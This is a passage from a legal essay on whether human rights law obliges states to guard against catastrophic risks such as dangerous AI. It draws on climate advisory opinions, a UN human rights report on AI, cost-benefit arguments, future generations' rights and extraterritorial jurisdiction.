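Climate change has since led two courts to demand more than ordinary care. In the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested, the court held that states must act with "enhanced due diligence". The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2025) summarises this as a duty to act with heightened care and promptness. The court dated the opinion, number 32/25, to 29 May 2025 and released it on 3 July. Its official summary lists nine elements:

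1. Assess the risks thoroughly and in detail. An authority that waits for complaints or accidents has not done this.
2. Take proactive and ambitious measures to avoid the worst climate scenarios. This element matters most for catastrophic risk, because it directs governments to the worst outcomes as well as the likeliest.
3. Use the best available science when designing policies and carrying them out. The court itself relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.
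4. Consider human rights in every climate policy, so that the policy does not create new victims. A reservoir that protects one town may drive people out of another.
5. Monitor the effects of the measures permanently, which rules out passing a law and forgetting it.
6. Comply strictly with people's rights to information, participation and access to justice.
7. Be transparent and accountable about the state's own climate action.
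8. Regulate and supervise corporate due diligence. The government has to check whether companies' own risk procedures work, including, in ways that raise separate questions, at companies based in the state that operate elsewhere.
9. Cooperate more with other states, particularly on technology, money and expertise.

Most of these elements also appear in the rubbish tip and mudslide cases, though here they are stated in stronger terms. The ambition in the second element, the supervision of corporate due diligence, and the duty to cooperate go furthest beyond those cases. In the court's view, states must cooperate on any problem that requires a collective solution, as well as on harm that crosses a border. Competition between AI developers in different countries fits that description.

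The opinion is not binding, but the court said that all members of the Organization of American States, including the United States and Canada, should take its interpretation into account.

### The stringent standard

On 23 July 2025, in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice held that the standard of due diligence for preventing harm to the climate is "stringent" because climate change is such a serious threat. The court considered climate treaties, human rights and the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. According to the American Society of International Law, this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's nearly eighty years.

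Due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. The state must actively seek scientific information, assess risks beforehand, follow relevant international standards and take precautions when the science is uncertain. It must notify and consult other states where appropriate. How much a state must do depends on its capabilities, so the court expects more of a rich country with good laboratories than of a poor one.

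The International Court of Justice said that a state may be responsible if it failed to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private companies' emissions, although those emissions are not automatically the state's own act. This is the same kind of fault as in *Velásquez Rodríguez*, applied to a whole economy.

The customary duty also binds states that have left the climate treaties or never joined them. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that the court regarded the duty as owed to the international community as a whole. Even a state that is not especially affected can therefore object to a breach, which would be valuable if the same rule applied to a danger that threatened everybody.

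### Beyond the climate

Neither court said whether its standard applies beyond the climate, but there are good arguments that the basic idea does. Both courts drew on general rules of prevention and required more care because the danger was grave. The seabed chamber had applied the same reasoning to mining in 2011. The Inter-American Court had also demanded "strict due diligence" before, in a 2009 judgment against Mexico about murdered women in Ciudad Juárez. Because of the pattern of killings there, it held that the police had to begin searching immediately when a woman went missing. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, credits the court with making history by establishing the enhanced standard, which is fair only as far as the climate goes.

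Another argument comes from the 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm by the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law. The articles define a significant risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers would describe the danger from AI. However, the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They would obviously cover a leaking reactor, but it is less clear that they cover an AI system that gives someone in another country instructions for making a virus.

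The courts' climate standard is hard to extend to AI, mainly because of the evidence they relied on. UCLouvain's *IACtHR, Advisory Opinion 32/25, 29 May 2025* explains that the Inter-American Court tied the enhanced standard to a climate emergency, which it defined by the urgency of action, the severity of the impacts and the complexity of the response. The court could find such an emergency because governments recognise the IPCC's reports. Governments have also agreed a temperature limit that courts can measure their policies against. AI has no such limit, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI has so far produced a preliminary report. A judge could demand stringent care over AI, but would first have to be satisfied that the danger was comparable, and would then have little to measure that care against.

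In its opinion, the Inter-American Court recognised a peremptory ban on conduct that does massive and irreversible damage to the environment, but this ban probably should not be extended to AI. The court described such damage as a risk "of an existential nature" and reasoned that other rights would be worthless without a habitable planet. A lawyer could make the same argument about surviving AI. But the court split four to three even on the climate, and it was considering ecosystems that scientists can already see deteriorating.

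The best reading is that the same degree of care applies to other grave dangers, but the evidence of danger and the suitable measures have to be worked out separately for each. The UN's human rights office has already tried to do this for AI.

### The UN human rights office on AI

The UN Human Rights Council requested the study in July 2025 in a resolution adopted without a vote, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). The office of the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, published the study as A/HRC/62/33 on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. As a UN report, it offers interpretations and recommendations but is not binding.

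García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* gives the fullest summary of High Commissioner Türk's position. It reports that Türk considers due diligence for AI to be an old standard applied to a new subject. His office traces the standard from *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* to Opinion 32/25, which it treats as the most advanced judicial statement of due diligence. The Inter-American Court did not extend enhanced due diligence beyond climate, but Türk's office applies it directly to AI. A court could adopt the office's reasoning but would not have to.

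The High Commissioner judges foreseeability by the "know or ought to know" test familiar from *Osman*, and considers that states ought to know of any risk already documented in scientific literature. This is persuasive for his examples, such as biased algorithms and automated errors, because those harms have happened many times. A claimant worried about pandemics could use the same reasoning if researchers had published tests in which a model helped people with dangerous laboratory work. The reasoning would be harder to apply to human extinction, where the literature consists largely of forecasts and argument.

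The report identifies four features that make AI hard to oversee. AI systems are opaque, and more so when several autonomous agents interact. They work at such a scale that a small error rate can quickly affect an entire population. They depend on huge quantities of data, which companies often collect in ways that intrude on privacy, and they may act on correlations that have no causal basis. Their supply chains are split among chip makers, cloud providers, data brokers, labelling contractors and deployers in many countries, so no single state supervises the whole chain.

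The High Commissioner considers that these features call for more diligence. Opacity and scale matter at least as much for a catastrophe as for a wrongly refused benefit. Fragmentation may matter less, because training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, and their governments know who they are.

The office then assigns four functions to states:

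- **Preventing harm by identifying risks.** States should require human rights impact assessments throughout a system's life, with special safeguards in areas such as welfare, policing, migration and the military. García Salamanca notes that many countries have no binding standards for systems that public bodies buy from private companies.
- **Regulating companies.** The office recommends a "smart mix" of voluntary and binding measures, and mentions the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act as emerging models. In higher-risk settings, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, regulators should be able to investigate companies and require independent audits.
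- **Providing accountability and remedies.** People should be able to contest decisions made with AI, and companies should not be able to defeat their claims by invoking trade secrets.
- **Ensuring participation and international cooperation.** The office bases this on Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That article gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs, so it supports participation much better than it supports cooperation between governments.

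The High Commissioner says that due diligence may require a state not to deploy an AI system in a high-impact area if officials cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks. He names law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military uses as such areas. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* describes the options as refraining from using certain systems or prohibiting them, so the recommendation also covers systems that private companies want to use.

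This would be a demanding rule for frontier AI, whose developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. But the rule applies to deployment, and thieves can steal a dangerous model, or it can cause harm during testing, before its developer releases it. The state would have to act earlier to address those dangers, for example by setting security requirements for training. García Salamanca also thinks the office's approach effectively makes states prove that a system is safe. That may be good policy, but the International Court refused to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*, and a UN office cannot overrule it.

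These summaries mention discrimination, surveillance, lost privacy, refused benefits and, in military and security settings, threats to life, but none mentions catastrophic risk. Türk warned of an "existential risk" in September, almost three months later, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026). Citing A/HRC/62/33 for a duty to prevent catastrophe therefore extends the report, much as the office extended the climate opinion. The extension is reasonable for prevention and company regulation, since a government that must assess an AI system for bias should not ignore evidence that it could kill people. It is weaker for the ban on deployment, because the office developed that ban for particular public services.

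Governments have so far been more cautious than the High Commissioner's office. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights, again without a vote. Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* that the call for human rights due diligence is in the preamble, not in the paragraphs that set out what states should do. García Salamanca raises the further problem that the High Commissioner proposed no binding way to enforce the standard against an unwilling government and ended by offering his office's advice.

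### A working checklist

The table below turns these sources into questions about a government with companies developing dangerous technology on its territory. A single failure does not automatically breach the right to life, because a court would consider the government's whole response and what further measures would have cost. None of the judgments listed binds the United States or China. For the United States, the closest equivalent is the duty of due diligence that the UN Human Rights Committee finds in the Covenant.

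| Duty | What compliance looks like | What failure looks like | Source and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out about the danger | Officials obtain companies' test results, commission independent assessments and repeat them as the technology changes | Nobody in government has asked for the evidence | Inter-American Court and International Court of Justice, advisory opinions; *Tătar*, a binding judgment on private life |
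| Pass adequate laws | The law covers licensing, operation, security and supervision, and compels companies to take precautions | The activity is legal by default, or the rules have no penalties | *Öneryıldız*, a binding judgment |
| Supervise and enforce | A named authority inspects companies, checks their corporate due diligence and can stop an unsafe activity | Agencies dispute who is responsible while the hazard remains | *Öneryıldız*, a binding judgment; both climate opinions, advisory |
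| Act on specific warnings | Officials answer a credible warning promptly and record their reasons | An expert report sits unanswered until people die | *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva*, binding judgments |
| Inform the public | People at risk learn what the danger is and how to protect themselves | The authorities keep the risk secret without good reason | *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva*, binding judgments |
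| Prepare for an emergency | Warning systems, evacuation plans and hospitals are ready | The government improvises after the disaster begins | *Budayeva*, a binding judgment; *General comment No. 36*, a non-binding interpretation |
| Keep measures up to date | The government reviews its rules when new evidence appears | Rules written for weaker technology stay in force unchanged | Seabed chamber (2011) and Inter-American Court, advisory opinions |
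| Cooperate with other states | Governments share warnings and work towards common standards | The government withholds a warning or refuses all talks | Both climate opinions, advisory and so far only about the climate |
| Refuse deployment | The state forbids a use whose serious risks nobody can assess or reduce | It allows the use and hopes that safeguards will follow | A/HRC/62/33, a UN report that recommends |
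| Investigate afterwards | An independent inquiry examines officials as well as companies, and prosecutors can bring charges for endangering life | The inquiry stops at the immediate cause, or the penalty is trivial | *Velásquez Rodríguez*, *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva*, binding judgments |

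## How far a state must go: cost, competing rights and people not yet born

A government that knows about a danger does not have to take every measure that might reduce it, because the duty must not impose a disproportionate burden. In *Budayeva*, the mudslide case, the European Court of Human Rights linked this limit to the choices officials must make about priorities and resources.

The state can also choose how to meet its duty. Druzin and colleagues note that *Budayeva* gives governments a margin of appreciation, the European Court's term for the discretion it allows national authorities. A government that has not used one measure may still meet its duty with another. For example, a claimant could not insist that a state cap the computing power companies use to train AI if mandatory testing and inspections gave similar protection. Russia lost in *Budayeva* because it had neither a working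 dam nor a warning system, so it could not point to an alternative measure.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the court allowed Switzerland less discretion over its climate aims than over how to achieve them. Governments have no agreed goals for AI, so a court would probably give them more discretion over their aims in that field, at least until they set a common standard.

### Rights that a restriction could affect

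Restricting AI can interfere with the rights to health and to the benefits of science. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life, including by mitigating disease outbreaks. Druzin and colleagues quote this recommendation and accept that AI may sometimes be the preferred way to advance human rights. The right to life can therefore support arguments against restrictions as well as for them, since a ban might delay a medicine that would have saved many people. But a patient who objected to the ban would have to show that the medicine was a real prospect, just as someone who fears a catastrophe would have to show that the-catastrophe was.

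Publishing research, or the numerical weights that determine how an AI model behaves, is arguably expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict expression only by law, and only as far as necessary for aims such as national security, public health and the rights of others. A ban on publishing instructions for making a virus more contagious would meet this test far more easily than a ban on publishing all research about large AI models.

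There is also a right to development. The UN General Assembly proclaimed it in a non-binding declaration in 1986, and Article 22 of the African Charter makes it binding on the charter's parties. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024), by the digital rights group Access Now, cites an estimate that North America earns at least 40% of the world's AI revenue. Rules that let a few established companies continue while keeping everyone else out could widen the gap between North America and other regions.

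Judges usually resolve such conflicts by asking whether a restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Preventing mass death is plainly a legitimate aim, so most of the argument would be about necessity. Druzin and colleagues contend that no scientific, medical or military purpose could justify developing AI if the unintended result were human extinction. They are right about that outcome, but a government has to decide while extinction is only a possibility, so it must weigh the benefits against a risk whose size is disputed.

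### What 8.2 million expected deaths would prove

Suppose that experts tell a government that a planned AI system has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth. Multiplying the two figures gives 8.2 million expected deaths:

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

This is an average over many imagined repetitions. In reality either everyone would die or, if the system caused no smaller disaster, nobody would.

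The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure, because AI has never caused an extinction. If the true chance is one in a million, the result falls to 8,200. At 10%, which some researchers cited by Druzin and colleagues consider possible, it rises to 820 million. The result also depends on the period, since a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

Even a reliable figure would not show that the government had broken the law. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so 8.2 million deaths is roughly seven years' worth. The UN Human Rights Committee includes traffic accidents among the dangers that states should address, but it expects reasonable measures, such as speed limits and vehicle standards, rather than a ban on cars. The average also leaves out the fact that extinction cannot be undone. A country can still change its laws and compensate bereaved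 families after seven years of road deaths, which would be impossible after human extinction.

A court would be more interested in what the government could have done. If a mandatory safety test cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.09%, it would prevent 820,000 expected deaths. If the developer responded by moving the project abroad, the test might prevent none. If the test also delayed a medicine that would have saved a million people, on these figures it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Each of these numbers is a guess, and small changes in them would reverse the result.

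Human rights law also forbids some trade-offs that would save lives overall. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. That case concerned killing by the state itself. Under the duty to protect, governments may consider how many lives are at stake when they set priorities, but they must still apply the legal test.

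A court would probably start with foreseeability and ask how the experts had arrived at 0.1%. Severity and reversibility would count heavily against the government, because the harm could not be greater and could not be undone. The court would then consider which measures were available, what they cost and whether they had a real prospect of reducing the danger. A government that had ignored the estimate would be in a weak position, but one that had examined it, found serious flaws and recorded its reasons would have a good defence, even if other experts still believed the figure.

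### Low probability and disastrous harm

The law between states already addresses unlikely disasters. In its articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, the International Law Commission (2001) assessed risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of its effects. The articles cover risks ranging from a high probability of significant harm, such as steady pollution of a river, to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which the Commission considered typical of exceptionally dangerous activities. They exclude a very small chance of harm that is significant but not disastrous, since otherwise they would cover almost everything people do.

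A 0.1% chance of killing everyone would fall easily within this definition if the estimate were sound. The Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer's confidence in its own product is not decisive. The duty also continues after an activity begins. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. An AI system could similarly become dangerous when its developer gives it new tools, or prove dangerous when researchers discover an ability that earlier tests missed.

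Under Article 3, the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or, failing that, to minimise the risk. This duty of due diligence includes a continuing effort to identify dangerous activities. Other states can request consultations but cannot veto the project. Article 10 lists what the governments should weigh, including the degree of risk to people in other countries, the activity's social and economic advantages, the cost of prevention and whether there is a safer alternative.

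The International Law Commission traced this standard partly to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had supplied to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued that diligence should be in proportion to "the magnitude of the subject". The tribunal leaned towards the American view, and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws if they were inadequate. A government that said its laws gave it no power to stop a dangerous AI project could expect the same criticism.

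The main difficulty in applying the articles to AI is still that they cover only harm from "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude matters such as monetary policy, and explained that the harm must not flow from "an intervening policy decision". In its example of a weapons store, the articles cover the risk that the store will explode, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war. An AI model that gives a terrorist instructions for making a virus looks more like the second case, because the terrorist decides to act on them. A system that disabled a foreign power grid without anyone telling it to would be closer to the first, although a government could argue that software has no physical quality.

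The articles are not a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note of" them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject. The articles are still good evidence of how the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm applies to a small chance of an enormous disaster.

### The dispute over costs and benefits

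Druzin and colleagues respond to critics who think that precaution would do more harm than good. Law professor John McGinnis, in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, whereas experts disagree about whether it threatens human existence. He would postpone regulation of that threat until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, in a 2019 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warn that precautionary rules would limit innovation and slow economic growth and social progress. They accept some regulation but object to barriers based on exaggerated fears or on a failure to see that existing or more targeted rules would be enough.

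Such critics often rely on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. But Sunstein made an exception, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators then need less evidence that harm is likely, and "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". They should still choose the cheapest way of achieving their aim.

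Druzin and colleagues conclude that Sunstein's work supports regulating AI's existential risk. They also note that international statements of the precautionary principle call for "cost-effective" measures, which is different from requiring the benefits to exceed the costs. Similarly, the European Commission said in 2000 that an economic cost-benefit analysis was not enough to decide whether a precautionary measure was proportionate.

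They are right about Sunstein, but cost-effectiveness can show only which of two ways to halve a risk is cheaper, not whether halving it is enough. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle is also difficult to apply if restricting AI could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by delaying a vaccine against a deadly pandemic. And because the principle is meant for risks whose probabilities cannot be estimated, anyone who relies on it cannot also treat 0.1% as a reliable estimate.

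Cost-benefit analysis does not necessarily favour McGinnis either, because the result depends on the probability of catastrophe. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value that American regulators use, 8.2 million expected deaths represent a loss of $82 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output. That would easily justify spending a great deal on prevention. At odds of one in a million, the expected loss is $82 billion.

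A human rights court could accept a government's judgment that a moratorium would cost too much without settling the economic dispute. But it should not accept a decision to do nothing until regulators know more, because due diligence includes finding out about the danger. The residual risk that German citizens had to bear in *Kalkar* was what remained after strict licensing, so the case does not support leaving a technology unexamined. Inspections and emergency plans also cost much less than a ban, so the economic objection to them is much weaker.

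### Speculative risks and present abuses

Access Now, which wants strong regulation of AI, objects to talk of catastrophe for a different reason. It argues that organisations concerned with existential risk, many of them linked to the effective altruism movement, distract the public from existing harms such as surveillance, online violence against women and images of child sexual abuse. It thinks this distraction suits companies that would rather avoid strict rules. It also describes the movement's approach as "radically utilitarian" and at odds with human rights.

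The last criticism is fair if it means that expected deaths should not override the rights of people who are suffering now, but it does not show that the deaths of millions fall outside human rights law. The duty to protect covers both a person whom an automated system wrongly denies medical treatment and a person whom an engineered virus might kill. Neither has to wait until the state has dealt with the other. Access Now also makes a prediction when it refers to "science fiction risks that will never materialize". A government that relied on that prediction would need evidence for it, as would a claimant who argued the opposite.

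Many measures, such as risk assessments and independent audits, would help with both kinds of harm because they could detect discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Access Now criticises the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty for their broad exemptions for national security and defence. People worried about catastrophe have as much reason to object, since a military system could be among the most dangerous.

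The objection is stronger when it concerns money and attention. A regulator with twenty inspectors cannot investigate everything, and lawyers can prove existing abuses more easily than future disasters. Some measures to prevent catastrophe could also harm people now. For example, to stop anyone from using a chatbot to design a weapon, a state might require companies to read all their users' conversations, which would seriously interfere with privacy. The state would have to show that less intrusive safeguards, such as checks on a few dangerous kinds of request, would not be enough.

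### Whether people not yet born have rights

The right to life clearly protects everyone now alive, but it is less certain whether it protects people who will be born in fifty years. *General comment No. 36* refers to the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, but it does so in a paragraph about the environment and does not say that future people already hold rights. In 2023 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child went a little further in a general comment on the environment. It recognised that children "constantly arriving" are also entitled to their rights, and that states are responsible for foreseeable environmental threats whose full effects may take decades to appear.

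The broadest statement is the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), which a group of experts adopted on 3 February 2023 after almost six years of work. Under these principles, future generations are legally entitled to all human rights, and states must protect them against substantial risks from companies as well as public bodies. The listed violations include:

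- developing or using AI systems that threaten future generations' full enjoyment of their rights;
- failing to protect them from biological risks;
- failing to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to them.

The experts also treat it as discrimination to value future lives less than present ones. Economists routinely do this in cost-benefit analysis. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as one today. But under the principles, any restrictions a state imposes for the sake of future generations must be reasonable and must not "impair or nullify" the rights of present generations.

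The Maastricht Principles are not a treaty, and their drafters describe them as partly a statement of existing law and partly a "progressive interpretation". The two are not always easy to separate. For example, the principles always place the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity, although the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*. The *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that international law has no authoritative definition of future generations, and defines them as generations that do not yet exist but will. It answers the objection that nobody can identify these people by saying that a state can owe duties to a group, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180.

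The courts are more cautious. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press book on future generations' environmental rights states that nobody can yet bring an international human rights case on behalf of future generations. It attributes this to the requirement of imminence, which can defeat a claim when a court considers whether the claimant is a victim, whether the state had to act, or whether its conduct caused the harm.

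### Neubauer and its limits

*Neubauer v. Germany* shows how a court can protect the future without giving rights to people who do not yet exist. Luisa Neubauer, a climate activist, and other mostly young complainants challenged Germany's 2019 climate law, which set emission targets only up to 2030. On 24 March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law was partly unconstitutional because Germany would use up so much of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 that it might later have to impose drastic restrictions on almost every part of life. The court ordered parliament to set targets for after 2030. Parliament then brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

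The complainants won because the law endangered their own future freedom. The court said that unborn people and future generations do not have individual fundamental rights, but it recognised an "objective" duty to protect them, which binds the state without giving any particular person a right to sue. It also confirmed that the state must protect life and health against climate change. It found that Germany had not breached that duty, because parliament had considerable discretion and its measures were not plainly inadequate.

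*Neubauer* offers limited support for a claim about AI. The winning argument depended on a carbon budget, in which every tonne Germany emits now leaves less for later, and AI development has no comparable budget. The decision also applies only the German constitution. It is more useful for showing that living people can sometimes challenge a present law because of what it will do to them decades later.

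### Herrler's argument

Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, proposes a moral basis for going further. He argues that a duty can exist before the people it protects. People born in the future will have human rights once they are born, and they will still need food, water and safe places to live. Because what we do now can affect them, he concludes that we already have "obligations with advance effect". A company that sells contaminated baby food with a two-year shelf life can wrong a child who was not yet conceived when it filled the jar, which supports his argument.

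Herrler also argues that ignoring serious risks to future people can be discrimination based on when someone is born. Existing law offers little support for this. Lists of forbidden grounds of discrimination include "birth", but the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets this as the circumstances of a person's birth, such as whether the parents were married. The lists are open-ended, though, so a court could add a new ground. Herrler presents his argument as mainly moral and accepts that future people cannot yet exercise legal rights.

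### If there are no future people

Human extinction creates a difficulty that climate change usually does not. Herrler assumes that people will live in the future, and the Maastricht Principles cover only generations that "will exist". If everyone dies, the people who would have been born never exist, so the state has not violated their rights. These theories would therefore protect the grandchildren of people who survived a disaster that killed 99% of humanity, but not the descendants whom complete extinction prevented.

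Herrler notices the problem, but replies that existential risks threaten the living conditions that future people need, rather than their status as holders of rights. This reply works if people survive on a ruined planet, but not if humanity dies out. Inventing a right to be born would not easily solve the problem either. The Maastricht experts expressly rejected any such right for embryos and foetuses, and any obligation to give birth, to protect women's control over their own bodies.

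This differs from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*. A major policy changes when couples meet and have children, so it changes which people are born. Someone who grows up in a damaged world may owe her existence to the policy that damaged it, which makes it hard to say that the policy left her worse off. Herrler thinks that theories based on rights avoid this difficulty more easily than theories that compare how well off people are. A person in the damaged world can complain that she has no clean water, even if other people might have been born in her place, but after extinction nobody is left to complain.

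The philosopher Michael Sandel wrote in 1986 that nuclear war would mean "the loss of the world", beyond the deaths of individuals, and that the language of individual rights could not express this. He may well be right. A state could still recognise a duty to humanity as a whole, or an objective duty like the one in *Neubauer*, but either would be different in kind from a duty owed to each person under the right to life.

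For most claims about AI, duties to living people are enough. Anything that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion living people, each with a right to life. A baby born this year could live beyond 2100, so her right covers dangers over most of the period people worry about with AI. John Knox, a former UN expert on human rights and the environment, argues that protecting today's children can address much of the harm to later generations. Comer (2025), in *Is There a Right to Protection Against Environmental Existential Threats?*, recommends relying on living people's rights because unborn people have none in law. She points to *Held v. Montana*, a climate case that sixteen young people won in 2023 under Montana's constitution, which protects the environment for "present and future generations".

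Duties to the living would do little about a danger that could arise only after everyone alive today had died, or about a decision that left humanity alive but permanently without good prospects. They might also justify less spending on prevention. According to Basson and colleagues, more than ten billion people will probably be born before the end of this century, and a government that counted their lives would have reason to accept much higher costs to prevent extinction. A court does not need to count future lives to find that a government should have inspected a dangerous laboratory, but it might need to count them to find that a government should have accepted a long and expensive moratorium.

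## Whether people abroad are owed protection from activity at home

State B can shut down the data centre on its territory at any time. The people of state C might die if the AI system helps someone make a pathogen, but they can neither shut down the data centre nor vote B's government out of office. They hold rights against B under a human rights treaty only if they are within B's jurisdiction, and courts disagree about whether they are.

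### Three kinds of control

A state can have jurisdiction in the human rights sense without any lawful authority. An army that illegally invades a neighbouring country still has to respect the rights of the people under its occupation.

Courts have long accepted that *control of territory* creates this relation outside a state's borders. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, its troops kept Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, from reaching land she owned in the north of the island. The European Court of Human Rights held in the 1990s that Turkey was responsible because its army controlled the area.

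*Control of a person* also creates jurisdiction. In 1999 Turkish agents took custody of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan on an aircraft at Nairobi airport. The European Court of Human Rights held that he came under Turkish jurisdiction as soon as Kenyan officials handed him over, although Turkey controlled no part of Kenya. It has since applied this reasoning to some attacks on people who were not in custody. In *Andreou v. Turkey*, forces in northern Cyprus fired on a crowd across the ceasefire line and wounded a woman on the other side. *Carter v. Russia* (2021) concerned Alexander Litvinenko, whom Russian agents poisoned in London. But in both cases state agents used violence against people close by, which is very different from a government's failure to supervise a company.

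B neither governs C nor holds its people in custody, so C's people would have to rely on *control of the source of harm*. Under this causal model, a state has human rights duties to people abroad if it controls an activity that foreseeably endangers them. Suppose fumes from a factory near a border make people ill on both sides. Without the causal model, the state that licensed the factory must protect people on its own side but owes nothing under human rights law to those across the border. The government across the border owes those people protection but cannot close the factory.

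### Where the causal model comes from

In 2016 Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about large construction projects in the Caribbean, which it feared could harm people throughout the region by damaging the sea. Colombia suggested that a regional treaty on the marine environment had created a zone in which member states owed human rights duties to everyone. The court rejected this argument in Advisory Opinion 23/17 of 15 November 2017, because jurisdiction depends on a state's relation to a person, and being in a particular area is not enough.

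The court then accepted that when damage crosses a border and violates people's rights, the victims are under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began, provided there is a causal link between what happened there and the violation. It reasoned that this state controls the activity and can stop it from causing harm.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was the first human rights tribunal to consider environmental harm across borders, according to the American Society of International Law's briefing, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*. A legal blog post, DIPublico's *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR*, calls it the first court to base jurisdiction on control over domestic activities, but criticizes it for giving no comprehensive guidance on the limits. The court did set some limits. Its own summary of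 the opinion describes jurisdiction outside a state's territory as exceptional, to be examined restrictively in each case. The court also required the damage to be significant.

The weakest part of the opinion is the step from controlling an activity to having jurisdiction over a person. In paragraph 81, the court said that a state has jurisdiction over a person when it exercises authority over her or has her under its effective control. In paragraph 102, the court treated control over the activity as enough, without explaining how controlling a factory amounts to controlling someone who lives downwind of it.

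The court also relied on the drafting of the American Convention. An early draft covered people in a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction", and the negotiators removed the mention of territory. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) does mention territory, so that argument does not apply to it. The opinion is not binding, and neither the United States nor Canada is a party to the American Convention. In its 2025 climate opinion, the court confirmed that the causal model also applies to greenhouse gas emissions.

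Two UN committees have taken a similar view. In 2019 sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the Committee on the Rights of the Child that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey had done too little about climate change. In *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021) and its decisions on the other four states, the Committee adopted the Inter-American test. It found that each state controlled the sources of emissions on its territory, and that the harm to children elsewhere was reasonably foreseeable. It also rejected the argument that a state escapes responsibility because other states contributed to the harm. The Committee still dismissed the complaints because the children had not gone to the national courts first. The decisions are not binding, and neither China nor the United Arab Emirates has accepted the complaints procedure.

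In paragraph 63 of *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee defined the people subject to a state's jurisdiction as those over whose enjoyment of the right to life it has power or effective control. These include people far away if the state's "military or other activities" affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Those activities are the state's own, so a claimant worried about a private data centre also needs paragraph 22. There the Committee said that states must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, are consistent with the right to life of people abroad if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable.

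The Committee applied paragraph 63 to a 2013 shipwreck that killed more than 200 migrants in the Mediterranean. The boat sank in waters where Malta was responsible for rescue, but Italian officials had taken the first distress calls and an Italian navy ship was nearby. The Committee found that this had created a special relationship of dependency, which brought the passengers within Italy's jurisdiction. Yuval Shany, lead author of the general comment, dissented with two colleagues. They thought the majority had confused people whom Italy could have brought under its control with people who were under its control. The same objection would apply to B, which could have protected the people of C but has never had control over them.

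### Duarte Agostinho and the European refusal

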